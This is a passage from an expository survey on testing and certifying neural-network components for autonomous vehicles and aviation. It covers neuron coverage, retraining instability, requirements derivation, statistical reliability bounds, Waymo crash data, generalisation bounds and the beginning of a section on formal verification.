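neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for some test input) / (total number of neurons).

The experiment used 15 networks for tasks including image recognition, steering and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code for every network. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeded 0.75 when scaled to between 0 and 1, was at most 34% for any network and at most 1.5% for the ImageNet networks. Even 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks.

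Neuron coverage therefore distinguishes between test suites with equal code coverage. But a tester also needs to know whether suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using 2,095 test suites and eight networks. They generated *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong answer, and modified the method to increase neuron coverage as well. They measured how coverage correlated with the share of attempts that succeeded. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less realistic images.

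Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that neuron coverage may still have uses, but their evidence counts against making it a target. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier, more favourable results. The methods that raised coverage also searched for adversarial examples, and that search probably found the faults.

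More elaborate measures have not clearly solved the problem. NLC, one of the leading ones, is based on how neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that it breaks two basic principles of coverage, that adding a test should never lower the total and that the order of the tests should not matter.

The most recent of these studies, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), applied several coverage measures to language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. They worked better as measures of variety, and reflected how varied the test inputs were in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, model and task. A tester could therefore use them to notice that a test suite is repetitive,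 but not to argue that it is sufficient.

This is perhaps unsurprising, because a neuron is a poor equivalent of a branch in a program. A branch has a condition that people can read, and the program treats every input that meets the condition in the same way. A neuron affects the output only in combination with others. If each of 1,000 neurons can be above or below its threshold, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and two tests could cover every neuron but only two of those combinations.

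### What a passed test shows about untested cases

Memorisation matters most when a tester draws conclusions from a passed test. A pass is evidence about neighbouring cases only if the component applies a rule that covers them too. Engineers trust the braking function at speeds and gaps that nobody tested because they can see that the code makes the same comparison every time.

A network that has memorised a training example may not apply a general rule to similar inputs. Suppose a detector's training set contains one photograph of an overturned lorry, a white one in daylight, and the test set contains a similar photograph. The detector passes by matching the two, and the tester records that it can recognise overturned lorries, but it may still miss an overturned red tanker at dusk. A pass on an ordinary car seen from behind is better evidence that the detector will recognise other such cars,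 because it has probably learned a pattern shared by thousands of examples, but the test record shows both results as passes.

Feldman and Zhang found hundreds of CIFAR-100 test images whose correct classification depended strongly on a single training image. Their influence scores could in principle help a tester identify passes that depend on one training image in this way, but computing the scores requires thousands of training runs.

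Without such a measurement, testers have to judge by eye how far beyond the tested inputs a result holds. Koopman and Wagner warn that a learned component may not respond similarly to inputs that people perceive as "almost the same". Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, recommend searching for test data that lower the component's score, since those data reveal faults. Even then, they say, a considerable number of inputs remain untested, with no guarantee of how the system will behave on them.

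Stored cases can sometimes replace a rule. They do for the storing learner below 20 m/s, where its stored speeds are closely spaced. This spacing is possible because the input is a single number. Photographs vary in so many ways that no collection could cover them as densely.

Even a component that has learned a rule may have learned the wrong one. The classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them applied a rule consistently, so a pass on one wolf in snow was evidence about other wolves in snow, but not about wolves on grass. To generalise from a pass, a tester therefore needs reason to believe that the component uses a rule and that the rule depends on the right features.

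### Retraining and revalidation

Researchers can test Koopman and Wagner's claim about small changes. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, then trained it again identically except for a single-bit change to one starting weight. This was about the smallest change possible, affecting roughly the eighth significant digit. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 31% and 41%. By the end of training, they were 90.0% and 90.1%.

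Networks with similar final accuracy can still give different answers. When Summers and Dinneen varied all the starting weights, the order of the data or other chance events, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images, although their accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. Changing a single bit in the starting weights produced roughly as much variation in performance as these larger changes. They argue that anything that alters the weights during training will have at least this much effect. They did not test changes to the photographs, but adding one to the training data also alters the weights.

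One result in *DeepXplore* points the other way. *DeepXplore* searched for inputs on which digit-recognition networks disagreed when their training sets, of about 60,000 digits, differed in size. When the sets differed by one example, the search found no such input within its limit of 1,000 steps. When they differed by 100, it took 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it took 257. Recognising handwritten digits is an easy task, so there may have been few borderline cases to disagree about, and a failed search doesn't prove that the networks agreed everywhere. Still, the result suggests that the effect of a small change depends on the task.

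Larger changes to the data can alter many answers while accuracy stays about the same. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of networks to predict properties of chemicals. The networks in each pair trained on separate random resamples of the same data, which had only about 40% of their examples in common. Across nine datasets, the networks' accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they gave different answers for 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases.

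One of these datasets has 242 test molecules and two possible answers. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.8 percentage points (about 4 molecules) and disagreed on 16.1% of the molecules (about 39). Replacing the less accurate network with the other would correct about 22 errors and introduce about 17 new ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a small improvement.

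*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a *negative flip* as an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how an update to driving or robotics software can likewise break some tests and repair others while the total number passed barely changes. For safety, the developer needs to compare results test by test, because one new error on a child in front of the car would matter more than seventeen on blurred photographs of distant pedestrians.

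Re-running every test can be expensive, especially if some take place on a track. For conventional software, engineers have spent about thirty years developing methods that analyse which parts of a program depend on an edit and select only the tests it could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that these methods don't apply directly to a retrained component, because retraining doesn't edit source code in a way they can analyse.

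Prastalo and Jablonka reduced this instability by averaging the predictions of five networks, each trained on a different resample of the data. This cut the share of changed answers by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy, but required five times as much computation. They also found a way to decide which answers to review that needs less computation. They retrained a network once and ranked the test cases by how much its predictions changed. The top 30% of cases contained between 58% and 100% of the answers that changed in other retrainings.

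The evidence supports Koopman and Wagner's conclusion more strongly than their description of the cause. Two CIFAR-10 networks disagree on only 11% of images, so retraining doesn't normally replace everything the network has learned. But nobody can tell beforehand which answers will change, and the changes also affect cases outside the test suite. A developer who skips revalidation after retraining is therefore relying on test results from a different network.

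### Writing requirements anyway

Engineers can rule out some wrong answers without a complete definition of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues give the example of a *partial specification* that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. Developers can use this rule during training or to discard detections of anything taller. Similarly, a pedestrian shouldn't disappear for one frame of a video and then return. Such rules can catch obvious errors, but a detector that never reports a pedestrian would also meet the height limit.

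Developers could also base requirements on human performance. For example, they could show people photographs with increasing amounts of blur, find the level at which people stop recognising pedestrians, and require the detector to work up to that level. People's judgements would then replace a formal definition of a pedestrian. Testers could also measure where changes to an image affect the detector and people differently. But this approach covers only the kinds of change that somebody thought to try, and human vision may be too low a standard at night.

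Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers usually collect one set of data and divide it, so the test set contains only what happened to be collected. Under the proposal, they would first describe the conditions of use, then collect test data to match, and only then design a training set. The paper illustrates this with a table of conditions and required detection rates.

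| Conditions | Share of test data | Pedestrians correctly classified | Vehicles correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Testing each row separately can reveal failures that an average hides. If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions, the required rates for pedestrians average 88%. A detector that classifies 98.4% of them correctly in the first three conditions and 60% on rainy nights averages 88.8%, so it would pass a single combined test but fail the last row.

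This proposal makes the requirements explicit enough for other people to criticise. However, it doesn't show that weather and time of day are the right conditions to list, so Koopman and Wagner's problem recurs in the choice of conditions. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 known hazards for computer vision, and testing them in combination would quickly become impractical. Developers who design training data to score well on test data they already know may also include examples very similar to the test cases, and the detector could then meet its requirements by memorising them. An independent tester could reduce this risk by publishing the table of conditions and keeping the test photographs secret.

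### The York case study

The most detailed reply is *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York. It derives requirements for a network that finds lane markings on a US motorway. A tracker uses the markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers it back. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide. The paper derives the requirements in steps, from the whole car down to the network.

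| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception system | The estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the allowed probability of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception system | Estimate the position of unseen markings from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds |
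| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889 |
| Network | Recall (the share of real markings that it finds) above 0.910 |
| Network | Precision (the share of its detections that are real markings) above 0.995 |
| Network | Mean squared position error below 0.66 |

Between the last two levels, the researchers write requirements for the component that contains the network, using a template with slots for the conditions, the measured quantity, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the level of confidence. Each requirement for the network has a documented link to the ones above it, so a developer can trace the reason precision must exceed 0.995 back to the danger of leaving the lane. These requirements are much more specific than "identify lane markings", and they show that a learned component can have requirements that are both measurable and traceable.

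Some of the links are weaker than others. To derive the accuracy requirement, Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed that errors in successive frames are related and calculated that at most 2.7% of outputs could be wrong, an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then lowered this to 0.889, citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system. The lower figure allows about four times as many errors, and they leave the full derivations to later work. They also state the limit on mean squared position error in metres, to match the 0.66 m limit it came from, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. An error of 0.81 m in every frame gives a mean squared error of just under 0.66 m², so a network could meet the requirement while exceeding the original 0.66 m limit.

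A more basic difficulty is that accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors come in the long runs that create danger. If each frame had an independent 11.1% chance of error, the chance of 143 given frames all being wrong would be about 10⁻¹³⁶. But a network that misreads the markings at a particular roadworks may do so in every frame until the car has passed. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often they cause the car to leave its lane. Memorisation makes long runs of errors more likely if the network handles familiar stretches of road by recalling them and has no rule for unfamiliar ones.

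Shahbeigi and colleagues say that probabilistic guarantees alone can't deal with systematic failures and that developers have to eliminate these failures. If validation reveals a failure that testers can reproduce, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the team has to repeat the safety process. Koopman and Wagner make a similar point about revalidation.

The researchers divide the operational design domain into smaller parts, such as sunshine and rain, and attach the network's requirements to each. They add parts until together these cover everything relevant to the network, but experts still have to decide what is relevant. The paper suggests that road surface matters and air temperature may not, and it allows for adding factors discovered later.

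The case study doesn't fully specify these parts. It also leaves the dataset requirements and the meaning of the confidence term to later work, and it doesn't test a trained network against the thresholds. So it shows how to justify a pass mark, but not yet how to choose the test data, and what the pass mark means depends on that data.

### When an algorithm already gives the right answer

Some learned components avoid most of these difficulties because they imitate an existing program. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with the company on how to show that the network complies with existing regulations. The function is at Design Assurance Level (DAL)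 D, near the bottom of the scale, because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

With a reference algorithm, nobody has to define the right answer or label examples by hand. Developers can run the algorithm on any valid input to produce as many training and test cases as their budget allows, including rare combinations. They can also measure exactly how far the network's answer is from the algorithm's, and repeat the comparison automatically after retraining.

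Memorisation is less of a concern here too, provided that the inputs are few and have known limits. Three inputs with 100 values each give a million combinations, and a computer can check them all. A network that had stored a fine enough table would be acceptable, just as the storing learner is acceptable in a vehicle that can't exceed 20 m/s. Ten such inputs give 10²⁰ combinations, so testers must again draw conclusions from a sample.

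The reference algorithm can itself be wrong. A network that perfectly imitated the braking function would also brake too late on a wet road, so engineers still have to validate the original requirement. The approach also requires an existing program that does the job, and none exists for recognising pedestrians.

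## How strong a guarantee can testing and learning theory give?

Without a reference algorithm, developers can test a pedestrian detector only on a sample of cases. If the sample meets certain conditions, they can then use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the detector fails on the rest.

### Tests without failures

Suppose a component fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. At any higher failure rate, n straight passes would have less than a 5% chance. After n passes and no failures, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

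By this rule, a detector that makes no errors on 10,000 images has an error rate of at most about 3 in 10,000. If it processes ten images a second, that still allows about 11 errors an hour. Most of these might be harmless because the next image corrects them, but the test doesn't show how many are.

For a component that runs continuously, the rule applies to hours instead of cases. A common target in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one unit or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

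### Tests with some failures

Most detectors fail some of their tests. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers this case. If the n test cases are independent, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability to δ gives

t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.0122. A detector that gets 2% of 10,000 test images wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most about 3.2%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds regardless of how many parameters the network has or how much it has memorised, because the test images were not used to choose it.

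The margin shrinks slowly, though. Reducing it from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million images. The inequality also gives a needlessly high limit when errors are rare. For a detector that makes no errors on 10,000 images, the limit on its error rate is 1.2%, compared with 0.03% under the 3/n rule.

### Three assumptions

Both calculations assume the test cases are independent, which images from a moving car usually aren't. If 10,000 images come from 100 short video clips, and the network is either right or wrong throughout each clip, the test effectively has only 100 cases. The upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score is then 3% instead of 0.03%, and Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.2 to 12 percentage points.

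The test cases must also come from the same distribution as the cases in use, unlike the storing learner's tests, which all stayed below 20 m/s. If 1% of a detector's use happens in conditions that the test omits, its true error rate can be up to about a percentage point above the limit, however many images the test contains. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee on unseen data requires inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. This requirement is extremely hard to meet when the permitted failure rate is very low. If the target is one failure per billion hours, a component that always fails in a situation that arises once in 100 million hours fails ten times as often as the target allows.

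Finally, developers must not use the test set to improve the model. If they test k versions and keep the best, the margin becomes √(ln(k/δ) / (2n)), or 2.2 percentage points for 1,000 versions and 10,000 images. This formula holds only if they fix the versions in advance, but in practice a team looks at the errors, changes the training data and tests again, so each version depends on earlier results. Cima and colleagues accept testing several models on one test set only under careful control, because it can invalidate the guarantee. A fresh test set solves the problem until the next retraining, which produces a new component that the earlier evidence doesn't cover.

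### The long history of the testing problem

Engineers encountered these numbers well before they used neural networks in vehicles. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies tested at once.

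They also checked whether developers could avoid this by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. At ten inputs a second, the target required a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

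Faster testing helps with some systems. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test should take only 16 days on average. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the same test takes over a million years. Modern computers can run many copies of a network in parallel, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers also have to check whether each answer is correct. For photographs, testers usually have to pay people to label them.

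Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. The two positions are compatible because claims of lower failure rates need more testing.

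For road vehicles, the natural comparison is with human drivers, who fail far more often than once per billion hours. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Their human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the 3/n rule, showing that a fleet matches this benchmark takes 275 million miles without a death. Showing that it is better than human drivers takes more driving if the difference is small, roughly 5 billion miles if the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower.

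Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimated that 100 cars driving nonstop would need more than 12 years to cover the failure-free miles, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Large fleets can therefore produce the evidence, but only after they are allowed on the road.

### What a driverless fleet has shown

In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published differences and percentages imply about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58.

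Three crashes are few enough that chance could have noticeably lowered the count. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is about 7.8 crashes, or 0.029 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so the fleet's rate of serious crashes is very probably at least seven times lower on the roads it covers. This is strong evidence, and nobody had evidence of this kind in 2016.

It is much weaker evidence about deaths. Fatal crashes are part of the serious category, so the same limit allows up to 2.9 of them per 100 million miles, well above the benchmark of 1.09 deaths. Even if none of the three crashes had been fatal, the limit would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly equal to the benchmark. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes.

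The mileage isn't enough to show that aviation's target is met either. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even if a type of failure had never happened in that time, its rate could still be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 280 times the target.

These figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by saying that smaller groups would give less statistical power, and that it assesses each new release separately before deployment. But if one release had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its serious crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. To apply the record of older versions to a new one, we have to assume that the update did not create a new kind of failure.

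Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get very little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped. The crash record is also for complete vehicles, whose sensors, other software and remote staff may compensate for a network's mistakes. A low crash rate therefore doesn't put a limit on how often the pedestrian detector is wrong.

The size of the improvement varies by type of crash and by city. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It estimated that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher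 on a small sample. The Institute could not calculate rates for other driverless companies because they don't publish their mileage.

### Bounds from the training set

Learning theory offers another approach, which is to limit the generalisation gap using the training data. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to a training score, because the training procedure chose the network for fitting those examples. The correction is the same as for a reused test set. If training could produce any of M networks, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

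√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This works well if M is small. For 1,000 possible models and 50,000 training images, the gap is at most 1 percentage point. But a network with 1.65 million 32-bit weights has 2^52,800,000 possible settings, and the formula then limits the gap to 1,913 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning it rules nothing out.

Many settings of the weights produce the same answers, so theorists developed a measure that counts behaviours rather than settings. The *VC dimension* of a class of models that give yes-or-no answers is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the rule "brake if the gap is below c", where training chooses c, can produce either answer for one gap. But it can't produce "brake" for the larger of two gaps and "don't brake" for the smaller,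 so its VC dimension is 1. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have a VC dimension of 3.

One standard version of the bound, for a VC dimension of d, is

gap ≤ √(8(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) bound limits the gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate on new data from the same distribution. The limit depends on the number of training examples and on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible the model class is. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 8 percentage points if d is 3. If d is 50,000, the formula gives a limit of 368 points, which guarantees nothing because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

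The random-label experiment shows why adjusting the formula cannot make this approach work for large networks. Zhang and colleagues' network had a gap of about 90 points between training and test accuracy with random labels. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples must allow for that gap even when the labels are true, although the measured gap with true labels was only 14 points.

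Some bounds use the size of the trained weights, which does vary from one trained network to another. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) report in *Bound to Disagree* that these norm-based bounds are also generally vacuous, and sometimes get larger as generalisation improves.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes

A more successful approach asks how briefly somebody could describe the trained network. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a code that turns strings of bits into networks, in which no valid string is the beginning of another. If the trained network has a string of L bits, then with probability 1 − δ,

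gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This is the earlier formula with 2^L in place of M. The analyst divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among all possible networks, giving a network described by an L-bit string a share of 2^(−L). Networks with shorter descriptions get larger shares and therefore tighter bounds.

| Length of the network's description | Largest gap, 50,000 examples | Largest gap, 1.28 million examples |
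|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 bits | 26 points | 5 points |
| 166,000 bits | 107 points | 21 points |
| 52.8 million bits (1.65 million weights, uncompressed) | 1,913 points | 378 points |

The third row gives the description length, in bits, for a network that has memorised random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes. The labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, and anyone with the network and the images could recover them, so we can't expect to compress the network below that size. The bound for 50,000 examples is then vacuous, as it should be. A network that has learned real patterns may have a much shorter description, and the bound can then be useful.

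The two learners in the braking example show the same contrast. Suppose their 1,000 training speeds were drawn at random from the range, and an answer counts as wrong if it is off by more than 10 cm. The formula learner has one constant, which takes 32 bits, so it is wrong on at most 11% of new speeds from that range. A plain table of 1,000 distances takes 32,000 bits, so its bound is vacuous. The compression bound therefore separates two learners that an ordinary held-out test could not, but the formula learner's guarantee still applies only up to 20 m/s.

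*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this idea from one network to a probability distribution over networks. The analyst chooses a *prior* distribution P without using the training data, and training produces a *posterior* distribution Q. A standard version for error rates is

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q, and it measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior, P. If Q is spread over many networks that fit the data well, it can stay closer to P than a distribution concentrated on one exact setting of the weights. The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, but a manufacturer normally installs one particular network.

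### How tight the best bounds are

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews the progress of these methods. One result, from 2022, guaranteed that a compressed version of the image network MobileViT had an error rate of at most 40.9% on ImageNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound proves that the network learned a great deal. But it still allows about two errors in every five images, which makes it of very little use to a safety engineer.

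The best recent results concern language models. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress a model by recording how to train it again. A student model generates candidate training texts from a shared random seed, and a stronger teacher model picks one. The code records only which candidate the teacher picked, which takes few bits when the student already resembles the teacher. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training without the teacher.

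Compressing a model takes about 1 bit per parameter when its size and training data are balanced efficiently, compared with about 4 for the best earlier methods. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters, and the bounds improve as models grow. A rough example is a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. If the tokens were independent, which they aren't, the compression formula would limit the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text to 13% of the loss's range at 1 bit per parameter and 26% at 4 bits. The loss measures how well the model predicts text, so even a small gap would not limit how often the model gives dangerous advice.

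Describing how further training changed a model takes fewer bits than describing the whole model, so *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the bits needed to describe the change in the parameters. This is valid only if the original model was not trained on the new examples, because the prior must not depend on them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a tighter PAC-Bayes formula to certify models that grade other models' answers.

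Many of these guarantees apply to a compressed or randomised model and not to the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend them to the original by using a simpler *surrogate* model that has a good bound of its own. Suppose the surrogate's error rate is at most 12%, and it disagrees with the original network on 3% of 10,000 new, unlabelled images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two disagree on at most 4.2% of all images. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most 16.2%. This bound holds with 90% confidence, because the surrogate's error bound and the disagreement bound each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

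If somebody labelled those 10,000 images, the developer could measure the network's error on them and add 1.2 points. Bounds from training data therefore add little evidence for a developer who can obtain a good test set. They are more useful when labels are scarce, and for explaining why large networks generalise at all.

### What the aviation studies concluded

Aviation researchers have examined whether such bounds could count as safety evidence. EASA and Daedalean began this work in their first joint project, CoDANN, which EASA published in 2020. The project studied a network that guides landings by camera. According to Cima and colleagues, who wrote the sequel, CoDANN classified the available types of bound and discussed how generalisation guarantees could contribute to a safety assessment when combined with other measures, such as filtering the network's outputs and monitoring its inputs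 during flight.

A later project for EASA, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), updated that classification and tested selected bounds on small experimental models, then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. For moderately sized networks, the bounds on the generalisation gap were precise enough to increase confidence that performance on the test set would persist. For deep networks, the results were "inconclusive". The network's architecture also affected different bounds differently, so a conclusion from one method didn't necessarily carry over to another.

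The project also examined how to check that data are complete and representative, which all of these bounds assume. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but none of the tools it tested could isolate even a few of them. All of the methods still needed careful expert analysis, so the statistical guarantee depends on expert judgement, which has no comparable guarantee.

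Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulations, error analysis and *conformal prediction*. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works with any network, but it again assumes that the held-out examples resemble those the network will receive in use. Galibert and colleagues also ask what 95% accuracy means for an industrial system when nobody knows how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. In later guidance, EASA nevertheless asks applicants for generalisation bounds.

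### Ways to reduce the amount of testing

The calculations for road tests and flight hours assume no knowledge of the component and count only ordinary operation. Engineers usually know something about the component and can choose what to test.

An assessor can combine testing with prior evidence. Suppose the assessor is already 90% sure that a component has no dangerous fault, and thinks that otherwise it fails slightly more than once per billion hours. By Bayes' rule, about 750 million failure-free hours raise the assessor's confidence to 95%, instead of the 3 billion needed without prior evidence. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no testing. The reduction in testing therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence, which somebody has to justify. A careful review might justify it for a short, readable program. A claim that a pedestrian detector has no dangerous fault is much less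 credible, since such networks normally make some errors even on familiar data.

Testers can also count more frequent events. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock's study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would reduce the requirement to about 1 million miles. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. This argument assumes that driverless cars' crashes are no more likely to be severe than human drivers' crashes. In Waymo's figures, about 1.6% of injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with 5.7% for the human benchmark. The difference favours Waymo, but it shows that the share of severe crashes can change substantially. A car that avoids most minor collisions but fails to recognise overturned lorries could have a higher share than human drivers.

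Simulation can supply far more miles than any road test. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulated sensors and road users behaving like real ones. The crashes also come from situations that human drivers handled badly. A network may fail in situations that people find easy, such as seeing a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus, and records of human crashes are unlikely to include many of these. If a simulator leaves out a problem that causes one failure per 10 million hours, no number of simulated hours can show that the real rate is lower than that.

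Targeted sampling concentrates tests on rare, dangerous situations. Suppose a car meets an overturned lorry once per 100,000 hours. Testers would need about 300 million hours of ordinary driving to see 3,000 of these encounters. If they stage 3,000 varied encounters instead and the car handles them all, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. Overturned lorries would then cause at most one failure per 100 million hours. This bound holds only if the testers know how often the situation occurs and the staged encounters vary in the same way as real ones.

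Putting an upper limit on the total failure rate also requires adding up the limits for every dangerous situation, including those nobody has thought of. Driving on real roads may not reveal these situations quickly. If a car meets some unlisted hazard once in 100 million hours on average, Waymo's whole fleet has only about a 10% chance of having encountered it in 11 million hours.

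## Can formal proof or a separate safety monitor avoid the problem?

Tests cover only a sample of cases, so a rare hazard can stay hidden for millions of hours. Engineers can avoid relying on a sample in two ways. They can prove mathematically that a network gives acceptable answers for every input in some region. Or they can assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and add a simpler program that stops its errors from causing accidents.

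### How a verifier works

A neural network *verifier* is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It tries either to prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output, or to find a *counterexample*, an input in the region that doesn't. If it does neither in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive.

One simple technique is *interval arithmetic*, in which the verifier works out the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two hidden units, and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is a car's position in metres to the right of the lane's centre, the output is the car's distance from the centre. Engineers might want to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5 when x is between −1 and 2.

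| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

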